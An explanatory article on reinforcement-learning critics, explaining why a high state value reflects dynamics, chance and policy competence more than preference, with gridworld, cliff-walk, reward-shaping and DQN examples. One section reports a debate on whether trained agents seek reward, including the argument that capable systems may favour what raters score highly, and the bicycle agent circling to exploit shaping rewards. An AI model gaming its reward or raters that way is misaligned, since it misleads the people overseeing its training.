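# Why a high critic value signals favorable circumstances, and how to find out what an agent prefers

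## What a critic computes and what it means for an agent to prefer something

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, and after each action the environment returns a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Many agents have an actor, which picks the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation onward. Because the critic produces one number per situation, researchers can draw a value map, which colors each state, screen or moment of play by that number.

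*Why?* (2021) introduces PolicyExplainer, a tool that draws such a map by putting a red box beside each state, darker where the value is higher. Suppose someone uses a map in this style to inspect an agent that plays a treasure-hunting game, and a screen with only a ladder on it is marked dark red. This doesn't show that the agent likes ladders. The ladder may lead to treasure, the screen may have no enemies, or this agent may climb well, and any of these would raise the value.

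The wording used to describe value maps makes them easy to misread. The description of PolicyExplainer says its boxes show value, but also that darker red means "higher rewards", which is a different quantity. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), which studies an agent that plays the survival game Crafter, uses the heading "Depression causes Suicide" for a passage where the critic's output falls to about zero once few rewards remain.

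### The quantities and their formulas

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, gives the standard definitions. The state, $s$, is a complete description of the environment at one moment. Agents often receive only an observation, a partial view such as the pixels on a screen. An action, $a$, is a move available to the agent. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state; in an actor-critic agent, it is the actor's output. The dynamics, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, so they include every random event in a game. The reward, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, is the number the environment gives the agent at step $t$.

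The return adds up the rewards from some moment onward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Suppose the discount is 0.9 and an agent gets no reward on its first two steps and 10 on the third. The third reward is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it adds 8.1 to the return.

Chance and the policy's own randomness make the return vary from one run to the next, so the remaining definitions use its expected value:

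$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G \mid s_0 = s]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a]$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The state value $V$ is the expected return from a state if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q$ is the expected return if the agent first takes a given action in that state and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $A = Q - V$, is how much better that action is than the policy's average.

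The small $\pi$ matters because the numbers change when the policy does. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the right-hand path gives 10 as the third reward and the left-hand path ends the game with nothing, so $Q$ is 8.1 for right and 0 for left. If the policy turns right 80% of the time, the fork has a value of 0.8 × 8.1 = 6.48, and the advantages are +1.62 for right and −6.48 for left. If the agent is then trained until it always turns right, the value of the fork rises to 8.1, even though the paths and their rewards are the same.

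The Bellman equation ties neighboring states together:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')]$$

The value of a state is the reward the agent expects on its next step plus the discounted value of the state it reaches. For the agent that always turns right, the three states on the path have values of 8.1, 9 and 10, while the rewards on the three steps are 0, 0 and 10. A map of these values shows all three states in shades of red, although only the last step gives a reward.

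### How training makes the critic a forecaster

In a large game nobody can work out these expectations exactly, so a network learns to approximate them. A course page titled *value advantage* writes the critic's training loss as

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}[(V_{\phi}(s_t) - G_t)^2]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights and $G_t$ for the return that the agent actually collected after step $t$. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared gap smaller. If the agent passes through one state a hundred times and goes on to collect 10 on half of those runs and 0 on the rest, the output with the smallest average error is 5, a return that no single run produced.

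Many algorithms do not wait for the whole return. They move the estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, a method known as temporal-difference learning. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the form it takes in Q-learning, an algorithm that learns action values directly:

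$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of each correction, and the maximum makes the estimate track the best available policy instead of the current one. The squared loss compares the critic's estimate with the return the agent collected, and the temporal-difference update compares it with the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of the reward to come. Neither formula has a term for what the agent pursues. Like a forecaster, a critic is good to the extent that its output matches later returns.

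*Understanding RL Vision* examines a network whose critic is unusually easy to interpret. The network plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each level. The coin is the only reward and its size never varies, so the critic's output estimates the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted by 0.999 per step. The article labels objects that raise this estimate "good news" and those that lower it "bad news", which suits a forecast. At one point the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, but the agent's behavior did not change.

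A forecast can also draw on facts that play no part in the agent's decisions. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with an autonomous vehicle that steers by road signs showing a direction and a distance. The vehicle follows the direction and ignores the distance, but the distance helps predict its return. At the first junction, both turns lead to routes of equal length, so the sign changes what the vehicle does without changing how far it travels. Beechey and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's behavior, the outcomes of that behavior, and predictions of those outcomes, which are what a value map shows. They criticize earlier explanation methods for conflating the three.

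Engineers train a critic because it helps the actor learn. The textbook *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in an excerpt on InformIT, gives two reasons: a learned value can turn a single +1 at the end of a task into a signal at every step, and it usually varies less than sampled returns do. The actor commonly learns from the advantage, which subtracts out the state's own value. At a state worth 90 where every action is equally good, all the advantages are zero and the actor gets no push, even though the value map shows 90. In ordinary actor-critic play, the actor then chooses without consulting the critic, so its choices can disagree with the critic's values. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports that success rose from 56.9% to 70.4% when actions were chosen using the critic's values for the real next states instead of a majority vote among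 the agent's own proposals.

### Three things "the agent wants it" can mean

Someone who says that an agent wants the treasure may mean that training rewards the agent for getting treasure. This usage is common in the field. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), for example, represents the agent's preferences with a reward function that is part of the agent's design. In this usage the statement is true by definition, and anyone can check it by reading the environment's code.

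The speaker may instead mean that the trained agent has a terminal preference for treasure, so it pursues treasure for its own sake and would do so even if it led to nothing further. Or the agent may have an instrumental preference, seeking treasure only for what it can reach from there, such as another room that the treasure unlocks. Both are claims about the trained network, and we can't establish either from the reward code.

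*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains the difference with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice looks the same in both cases, but a helpful assistant would cook more vegetables for her in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

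Marklund and colleagues also build a three-state environment to illustrate this numerically. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave has a small probability of reaching the instrumental state, where the reward is −1. One more move reaches the terminal goal, which gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the common state. With a large reward of 20 and a probability of 1/15, as in their drawings, a full round takes 17 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 1.12 per step. They measure value as future reward in excess of this long-run average. From the instrumental state, the next two steps yield 19, compared with 2.24 at the average rate, so its value is about 16.8 higher than the common state's. The terminal goal's value is about 18.9 higher, so the two states have similar values even though their rewards are −1 and 20.

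Treating those values as rewards would be a serious mistake. Marklund and colleagues prove that if a designer mixes even a little of the value into the reward, then for a large enough prize and a small enough probability, an agent maximizing the mixture stays in the instrumental state forever. It earns a reward of −1 per step, the worst average the environment allows.

Values are also an unreliable guide to preference when the policy is suboptimal, as most learned policies are. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that such a policy's value function need not match the agent's utility, and that the preferences it implies among suboptimal prospects may be the reverse of the agent's own.

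### Whether a trained agent pursues reward

An agent trained on a reward may not pursue that reward, so the reward code alone does not establish the trained network's goal. OpenAI's introduction states that the agent's goal is to maximize its cumulative reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He limits his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. PPO, the algorithm used to train the CoinRun agent, is one of them.

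Turner starts with the mechanics of training, in which reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. At that moment the robot's network is processing trash and cans, so training strengthens the routines that find trash and put it away. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it has never acted for the sake of the button and has no evident reason to seize it.

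Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce reward-seekers, because it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it. He also defines a reward optimizer in a way an experimenter could use, as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward.

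Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that this underrates the pressure from training, because gradient descent selects for policies that collect a lot of reward. He argued that in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, and he expects training to favor it over time. Lukas Finnveden explained that when human ratings provide the reward, ratings and real quality nearly always differ a little, so an agent that reasons about what the rater will score highly does slightly better almost every time. Steve Byrnes took a middle position, saying he would have written that agents will not *necessarily* try to maximize reward, since other features of training, such as regularization (a penalty that favors simpler networks), can favor a policy that earns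 slightly less.

Christiano's argument assumes that the agent understands how its reward is produced. A small network that sees one 64-by-64 image of a platform game at a time almost certainly does not, so Turner's account is more plausible for game-playing agents. Which account fits more capable systems is an open empirical question. Neither account implies that the reward function describes what the trained agent pursues. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx attributes the problem to two conflicting demands on the concept of reward, that it provide update signals and that it be what the agent tries to achieve.

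The critic's output does not show whether an agent pursues red objects or reward. If one agent of each kind is trained in the environment with the red goal, and both reach the goal equally fast, their returns are identical. The critic learns from returns, so their value maps are identical too.

A value map shows how much reward the current policy can expect to collect from each state in its environment. This depends on the environment's dynamics, chance and how well the policy performs from that state, as well as on the reward itself, so a state with a higher value (darker red on the map) need not contain anything the agent prefers. The worked examples test this claim while holding fixed the discount, exploration bonuses (extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states) and estimation error, which also affect the critic's estimate.

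## Why a state scores high: dynamics, chance and the policy's competence

A gridworld is a game in which an agent moves one cell at a time on a board. Suppose an agent has learned to play in a gridworld with five rooms and begins each episode in one of them. Four rooms each contain a piece of cheese that gives a reward of 10, and the fifth contains crumbs that give 5. Nothing else gives a reward, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the food or fails. The discount is 1, training adds no exploration bonus, and the critic's output equals the true expected return.

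Room A is safe, so the agent always gets the cheese and the room's value is 10. In room B the agent must cross two icy steps, each with a 0.2 chance of a fatal slip. It survives both with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the value is 6.4. Room C has its cheese behind a door that opens on half of the runs, so its value is 5. Room D has neither ice nor a door, but the route to the cheese passes two junctions. The policy turns correctly with probability 0.6 at each, and an error ends the episode, so the agent gets the cheese on 36% of runs and the value is 3.6. Room E has only the crumbs, which the agent always reaches, so its value is 5.

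| Room | What stands in the way | Chance of cheese | Chance of crumbs | Value | Value under perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | two icy steps | 0.64 | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| C | a door that opens half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| D | two junctions | 0.36 | 0 | 3.6 | 10 |
| E | nothing | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Rooms A and D offer the same cheese on the same terms, but a value map of this gridworld would color A darkest and D palest, only because the agent plays D badly. The colors therefore don't show that the agent likes A and dislikes D.

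The last column shows how far the policy falls short in each room. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018, chapter "Finite Markov Decision Processes"), the field's standard textbook, defines the optimal value of a state, $V^*$, as the largest expected return that any policy achieves from there. The difference between $V^*$ and $V^\pi$ measures how much return the policy loses through lack of competence. It is 6.4 in room D and 0 in the other four rooms. No policy can do better in B or C, because the ice and the door are part of the dynamics.

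Room E gives a small prize for certain, and room C gives a coin flip for a large one. The two rooms have the same value because the value is an average over possible outcomes.

### Expected visits times reward

The table's arithmetic follows a general rule. Each reward in the return comes from some event, such as eating the cheese, so one can group the terms by event. Let $N^\pi(s,e)$ be the expected number of times that event $e$ happens after the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, with later occurrences discounted:

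$$N^\pi(s,e) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \Pr(\text{event } e \text{ happens at step } t \mid s_0 = s, \pi)$$

Then, with $r(e)$ for the reward that the event gives,

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_e N^\pi(s,e)\, r(e)$$

In the five rooms, each event happens at most once and nothing is discounted, so the expected visits equal the probabilities in the table. Room D has 0.36 expected visits to cheese, each worth 10. In a game where the agent can collect a prize repeatedly, the expected visits can exceed 1.

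The reward $r(e)$ does not depend on the starting state $s$. Cheese gives 10 whether the agent began in A or in D. Subtracting the formula for one state from the formula for another therefore leaves

$$V^\pi(s_1) - V^\pi(s_2) = \sum_e \left[N^\pi(s_1,e) - N^\pi(s_2,e)\right] r(e)$$

If two states differ in value, the policy must reach some rewarded event more often from one than from the other. The rewards set the size of the gap, but they can't create one without that difference in frequency. This holds even for rooms A and E, where the prizes differ. Their gap of 5 comes from one more visit to cheese, which adds 10, and one fewer visit to crumbs, which subtracts 5.

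However, two states can have equal values but different expected visits. Rooms C and E have equal values because half an expected visit to cheese happens to be worth as much as one expected visit to crumbs. If the designer raises the cheese reward to 20 and the policy stays the same, C's value rises to 10 and E's stays at 5, although the expected visits have not changed.

A preference can affect a value only through the policy, by changing which events the agent reaches. Many combinations of visits and rewards add up to the same value, so the combination that produced it cannot be inferred from the value alone. Recovering the parts requires splitting the critic's output by source of reward, and finding out whether the agent would take cheese over crumbs requires offering it both.

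### How much of the score is due to each cause

A low score can be due to bad luck, bad play or both. Rooms B and D each have a single problem, so the cause is clear. When a state has two problems, it is unclear how much of the low score is due to bad luck and how much to bad play.

Suppose a sixth room has both the ice of room B and the junctions of room D. The agent survives the ice with probability 0.64 and then makes both turns correctly with probability 0.36, so it gets the cheese with probability 0.2304 and the room has a value of 2.304. That is 7.696 below the value of the safe room. The table gives the room's value with each problem present or absent.

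| | Ice on the path | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| The policy turns correctly 60% of the time | 2.304 | 3.6 |
| The policy always turns correctly | 6.4 | 10 |

Removing the ice first raises the value from 2.304 to 3.6, a gain of 1.296. Perfect turns then raise it to 10, a gain of 6.4. If perfect turns come first, they add 4.096, and removing the ice then adds 3.6. The total gain is 7.696 in both cases, but removing the ice accounts for 17% of it when done first and 47% when done second.

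This is because clearing the ice only helps on runs where the agent goes on to make both turns. While the policy gets lost 64% of the time, most runs saved from the ice end at a junction anyway, but once the policy makes every turn correctly, all of those runs reach the cheese.

Averaging over all the orders gives a single answer, the Shapley value from game theory, after which Beechey and colleagues named their framework. In this room it assigns 2.448 of the gap to the ice and 5.248 to the turns. These shares add up to the whole gap, but averaging is only one convention for dividing credit. Another is to compare logarithms, which turn the product of probabilities into a sum, so the order stops mattering. On that scale the ice accounts for about 30% of the gap, compared with 32% under the Shapley average. The logarithm works here because each problem multiplies the room's whole value. If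 the agent also collected crumbs before it reached the ice, every value in the table would rise by 5, and the logarithmic shares would depend on the order again.

A statement such as "40% of this state's low value is due to the dynamics" is therefore incomplete without the order or the averaging rule. It is safer to report a specific comparison, such as that perfect turns would raise the room's value from 2.304 to 6.4 with the ice in place. That result doesn't depend on the choice of order.

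### The same grid under two policies

Sutton and Barto's chapter contains a five-by-five grid in which the effect of the policy is easy to check by hand. The agent can move north, south, east or west. A move off the edge leaves the agent where it is and gives a reward of −1. Any move from the top square of the second column gives 10 and takes the agent to the bottom of that column. Any move from the top square of the fourth column gives 5 and takes the agent to the middle of that column. All other moves give 0, the discount is 0.9, and the game never ends.

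*Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the value of every cell under two policies, one that picks each of the four moves with equal probability and one that plays optimally. Each cell below shows the value under random moves, then under optimal play.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3.3 / 22.0 | 8.8 / 24.4 (the +10 square) | 4.4 / 22.0 | 5.3 / 19.4 (the +5 square) | 1.5 / 17.5 |
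| Row 2 | 1.5 / 19.8 | 3.0 / 22.0 | 2.3 / 19.8 | 1.9 / 17.8 | 0.5 / 16.0 |
| Row 3 | 0.1 / 17.8 | 0.7 / 19.8 | 0.7 / 17.8 | 0.4 / 16.0 | −0.4 / 14.4 |
| Row 4 | −1.0 / 16.0 | −0.4 / 17.8 | −0.4 / 16.0 | −0.6 / 14.4 | −1.2 / 13.0 |
| Row 5 | −1.9 / 14.4 | −1.3 / 16.0 | −1.2 / 14.4 | −1.4 / 13.0 | −2.0 / 11.7 |

Under random moves, the top-left corner has a value of 3.3 and the +5 square has a value of 5.3. Under optimal play the order reverses, with the corner at 22.0 and the +5 square at 19.4. The +5 square falls from the second-highest value on the grid to the eighth. The rewards, dynamics and discount are the same in both cases, so the change in policy causes the reversal.

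These values follow from the Bellman equation. Under the random policy, two of the four moves from the corner hit a wall. Each gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent in the corner, so it contributes −1 + 0.9 × 3.3 = 1.97. The move east reaches the +10 square and contributes 0.9 × 8.8 = 7.92, and the move south contributes 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. The average of the four is 3.3. The corner's value is this low, even though it is next to the best square on the board, because the random agent moves onto that square only a quarter of the time.

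An optimal agent in the corner steps east and then repeats a five-step loop, with one step to collect the 10 and four to walk back up the column. The +10 square is therefore worth $10/(1 - 0.9^5) = 24.4$, and the corner, one step away, is worth 0.9 times as much. From the +5 square, the same agent collects 5, lands in the middle row, and needs four more moves to reach the +10 square. The later visits to the +10 square add 14.4 after discounting, for a total of 19.4.

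Under optimal play, the corner's value of 22.0 comes from 2.2 expected discounted visits to the +10 square and none to the +5 square. The +5 square's value of 19.4 comes from the agent's initial visit there and 1.44 discounted visits to the +10 square, so the +10 square accounts for about three quarters of it.

In Sutton and Barto's gridworld, an agent that moves at random gets +10 for leaving one square, but that square's value is only 8.8. Sutton and Barto explain that the agent lands on the bottom row, where it is likely to hit the edge. The square with a +5 reward has a value above 5 because the agent lands in the middle of the grid, where the chance of reaching a reward outweighs the risk of hitting the edge.

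A state can even be hopeless for one policy and ordinary for another. In a golf example from the same chapter, every stroke gives a reward of −1, so the value of a ball's position is minus the number of strokes still needed. The value of the tee is −6 for a player who uses only a putter and −3 for a player who can choose any club and needs two drives and a putt. A ball in the sand has a value of minus infinity for the player who only putts, because a putter never gets it out.

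### Walking beside a cliff

The ice in room B is dangerous to every agent that crosses it. Other hazards are dangerous only to agents that make mistakes, as in Sutton and Barto's cliff walk. An agent crosses a grid from a start cell to a goal cell, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. Each step gives a reward of −1. A step off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Nothing in the environment is random, so the agent always moves in the direction it chooses.

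For an agent that never errs, the best route runs right along the edge, and the value of an edge cell is minus the number of steps left to the goal. Now suppose the agent picks a random move 10% of the time, as many agents do during training to explore. One of the four possible moves leads off the cliff, so each step along the edge carries a 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025 chance of a fall. This lowers the expected return by 2.5 per step, not counting the walk back from the start. Over ten cells of cliff, the chance of at least one fall is about 22%. Moving one row up adds two steps to the trip but removes almost all of the risk, so the detour raises this agent's expected return, while it would lower the return of an agent that never errs.

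Sutton and Barto compare two learning algorithms on this task. Q-learning, whose update takes the maximum over the next actions, learns the values of the error-free policy. It settles on the edge path, where the agent sometimes falls because it still makes random moves. Sarsa's update instead uses the next action the agent actually takes, random moves included. Sarsa learns the longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward per episode during training. If the share of random moves shrinks gradually to zero, both algorithms arrive at the optimal path.

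So critics trained by Q-learning and Sarsa give different values to the same edge cell because they evaluate different policies. To read a value map, one has to know whether it describes the policy the agent follows, including its random moves, or an idealized version of that policy. A pale strip of cells beside the cliff on a Sarsa map is a sign that the agent slips there. A Q-learning map can show the same cells as darker even though the Q-learning agent falls more often.

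Another grid in the book has a wind that pushes the agent upward in the middle columns. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the quickest route to the goal takes 15 steps. An agent that explores by moving at random 10% of the time averages about 17 steps. The start cell has a value of −15 under the best policy and about −17 under this one. This policy's lower competence accounts for the difference of about 2.

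Whether a loss counts as dynamics or competence depends partly on where the engineer draws the boundary of the agent. Under the rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, which for a robot usually includes the motors. If a robot turns the wrong way, the loss counts against competence when its network chose the wrong turn, but as dynamics when the network chose correctly and a worn motor slipped. The value of the state is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

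### Changing the map without changing the behavior

In these examples, the map changed because the agent's play or its surroundings changed. A designer can also change a map without changing the agent's behavior.

The simplest way to change a state's value without changing the agent's preferences is to add a constant to every reward. Sutton and Barto set this as an exercise for their five-by-five grid, where play never ends. With a discount of 0.9, an extra 1 per step adds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to the value of every cell, so under random moves the bottom-right corner rises from −2.0 to +8.0. Every option gains the same amount, so comparisons between actions don't change, and a negative value in such a game doesn't show that the agent dislikes the place.

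This shift is unsafe in a game with an end. If each step of the cliff walk gave +1 instead of costing 1, the agent would do best never to reach the goal. A safe change has to cancel out over the episode, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of one. They studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards during training to guide the agent. Their method begins with a potential, $\Phi(s)$, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. On every move from $s$ to $s'$ the agent receives, on top of the ordinary reward, the discounted change in potential:

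$$F(s,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole episode these extras collapse. The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the discount makes the two cancel exactly. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result for an episode of $T$ steps, where $G$ is the ordinary return and $G'$ the return with shaping:

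$$G' = G + \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, all that remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, a fixed amount that depends on the starting state and on nothing the agent does. Every policy loses the same amount from a given state, so for any policy

$$V'^{\pi}(s) = V^\pi(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) derives the result for optimal play by subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation and rearranging, and adds that the identities hold for every policy. Subtracting the same $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action in a state leaves the ranking of actions and all the advantages unchanged.

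Shaping rewards with a potential can reverse the ranking of states without changing the agent's best choice. Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with one door to room A, worth 10, and one to room D, worth 3.6. A designer sets the potential to 6.4 at the entrance of A, −6.4 at the entrance of D, and 0 everywhere else. The map now gives A a value of 10 − 6.4 = 3.6 and D a value of 3.6 + 6.4 = 10. But walking into A now adds 6.4 to the reward, and walking into D subtracts 6.4. Seen from the corridor, A is still worth 6.4 + 3.6 = 10 and D is still worth −6.4 + 10 = 3.6. An agent that plays well under these rewards therefore goes to A, even though D has the highest value on its map.

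The most extreme choice of potential is the value function itself, which makes the new value function zero, as the course notes *Reward Shaping* point out. The notes credit an earlier result much like that of Ng and colleagues to Porteus in 1975. In Room D, the first junction has a value of 3.6 and the second a value of 6. With $\Phi = V^\pi$, a correct turn at the first junction gives a reward of 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 and a wrong one gives 0 − 3.6 = −3.6. The policy turns correctly 60% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.6 × 2.4 − 0.4 × 3.6 = 0. At the second junction a correct turn gives 10 − 6 = 4 and a wrong one gives −6, which also averages to zero. The new value is therefore zero at both junctions, but the correct turn still beats the wrong one by 6 at the first and by 10 at the second, as in the original game.

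The rewards 2.4 and −3.6 are the advantages of the two turns. Using the value function as the potential leaves only the advantage in the action values, and the advantage is what an actor commonly learns from. The map can therefore become uniform without losing the information that guides the agent's training.

Using the optimal value $V^*$ as the potential gives another map, in which each state's value becomes $V^\pi(s) - V^*(s)$, the negative of the competence shortfall. Rooms A, B, C and E go to zero and room D goes to −6.4. An engineer who could compute $V^*$ would find this map more useful than the original for locating the agent's mistakes. Klassen notes that this potential would make learning easy, because the optimal value function is then zero everywhere, and that designers might therefore try to approximate it. The slides give an example from the 1999 paper, a grid where each step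 gives a reward of −1 and a move goes the intended way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential there is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a cell eight steps away gets −10. This rough estimate of $V^*$ depends only on the distance and how often moves go the intended way.

#### Where the guarantee holds

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why the potential has to be zero at the end of an episode. The method takes back each added potential on the next move, and there is no next move after the last state. In room D, suppose the dead end after a wrong turn had a potential of 12. An agent whose episode ended there would keep the 12, which is more than the 10 for the cheese, so the best policy would be to go to the dead end.

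Extra rewards that do not come from a potential can also mislead an agent, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to this cause. Klassen quotes one that Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998. They trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding toward the goal but not penalizing it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. Klassen's slides simplify this by giving each step a reward of −1 and each step toward the goal an extra 3. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat the pair forever. Under a potential, the backward step also loses 3, so the pair totals −2, as it did without shaping, and the agent no longer gains by riding in circles.

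Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about how the environment works, any other change to the rewards may lead to a worse policy in some environment, except for simple rescalings such as multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this work and characterizes all the changes that leave the optimal policies the same. This matters when inferring a reward function from an agent's behavior, since many reward functions, each with its own value map, can fit the same optimal behavior.

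For agents that learn action values, the equivalence holds throughout training, not only at its end. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents, one that receives shaping rewards and one that receives none but starts with the potential already added to its table of action values. Wiewiora proved by induction that if both agents have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount, so the tables always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. If the agents choose actions by comparing the values within a state, as almost all do, they also have the same probability of each next action. Two agents can therefore behave alike throughout training even though their value maps always differ.

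The proof concerns exact tables, but large agents use networks. One map may be easier for a network to learn than another, so two potentials that are equivalent on paper can produce different agents after limited training. Engineers use shaping because it speeds up learning. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews when the classical guarantee, which assumes a fixed potential, still holds in modern training pipelines with features such as reward normalization. The review describes the relationship between the shaping signal's rate of change and the learner's stability as unresolved. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses an older result, that the best policies stay the same even while the potential changes, to keep improving the potential throughout training.

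Someone who inspects a trained agent may therefore be looking at a critic trained on shaped rewards without knowing it. The training code shows whether the rewards included a potential $\Phi$. If they did, adding $\Phi(s)$ back to the critic's output recovers the value of the state in the original game. If the potential changed during training, the correct version to add back is the one the critic last learned from.

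## What published value plots show, from Atari games to robots

Researchers have published plots of trained critics since deep networks first learned to play video games. The best-known come from DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained networks on seven Atari 2600 games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and extended the method to 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015).

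The deep Q-network (DQN) agent learns by Q-learning. It receives the four most recent screen images and outputs an action value for every joystick move. The value of a screen is the largest of these.

### The units of DQN's values

As with shaping, the critic in these plots learned from altered rewards. During training, the DeepMind team replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, a step called reward clipping. Scores differ greatly in scale from game to game, and clipping made it easier to use the same learning rate for every game. Both papers acknowledge a drawback, which is that the agent can't tell a large reward from a small one.

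Clipping sets every $r(e)$ in the formula for expected visits times reward to 1 or −1. In a game with no negative rewards, a screen's value is then the discounted number of scoring events the agent can expect. A 10-point target and a 500-point bonus each add 1, so if one screen has a higher value than another, the agent expects to score more often or sooner from there.

The values are therefore much smaller than game scores. The 2013 agent averaged 168 points a game in Breakout, while the values in the 2015 plot for that game run from about 17 to a little over 23. Discounting also shrinks them. DQN's discount in the 2015 paper is 0.99 per decision, so a reward of 1 that is 100 decisions away adds only 0.37.

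In games with several lives, the 2015 team also ended the training episode whenever the agent lost one. The critic therefore learned to predict rewards only up to the next death, even when the game would continue. A low value on a dangerous screen partly reflects this rule.

### Seaquest: the value of an approaching target

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and fires torpedoes at enemies. In their 2013 paper, Mnih and colleagues plotted the critic's output over 30 frames of play. The value jumps when an enemy appears on the left of the screen and peaks as the agent's torpedo is about to hit. It falls back to roughly its original level after the enemy disappears.

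The value in this curve rises when the enemy appears because the agent can usually hit it, which brings a reward of 1 closer. With a discount of 0.99, a hit 20 decisions away adds 0.82 to the value and a hit 2 decisions away adds 0.98. Once the agent has the reward, the value falls back, as it does in Crafter when few rewards remain. These changes in expected reward explain the curve without assuming that the agent welcomed the enemy, enjoyed the attack or felt let down afterward.

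The value is already above zero before the enemy appears, because the agent can expect to meet other enemies later. The jump measures how much better the agent's prospects are with a target on the screen than without one. It also depends on the agent's aim. If an agent could neither hit enemies nor avoid them, an enemy's arrival would lower its value.

Another plot in the 2013 paper shows the critic's average output on a fixed set of screens, collected by random play before training began. In Breakout and Seaquest, this average rose smoothly during training, while the agent's score per game went up and down. The screens and the rules of the game stayed the same, so neither can explain the rise. Part of it comes from the agent getting better at the game. The rest comes from the critic learning where rewards are, and possibly from overestimation, since Q-learning takes the maximum of several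 noisy estimates.

### Space Invaders: two kinds of screen with high values

The 2015 paper contains a more elaborate picture, drawn from two hours of play in Space Invaders, a game in which the player shoots at rows of descending ships. The team used t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat page, to arrange game screens by the activity they produced in the network's last hidden layer. The team then colored each point by its value, from dark blue (lowest) to dark red (highest).

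Screens full of ships and screens with almost none left both have high values, while half-cleared screens have lower ones. Mnih and colleagues explain in the caption that clearing a screen brings a new one full of ships, while a half-cleared screen offers less immediate reward. Someone who looked only at the full screens might instead conclude that the agent likes crowds of enemies, or, from only the nearly empty ones, that it likes a tidy screen.

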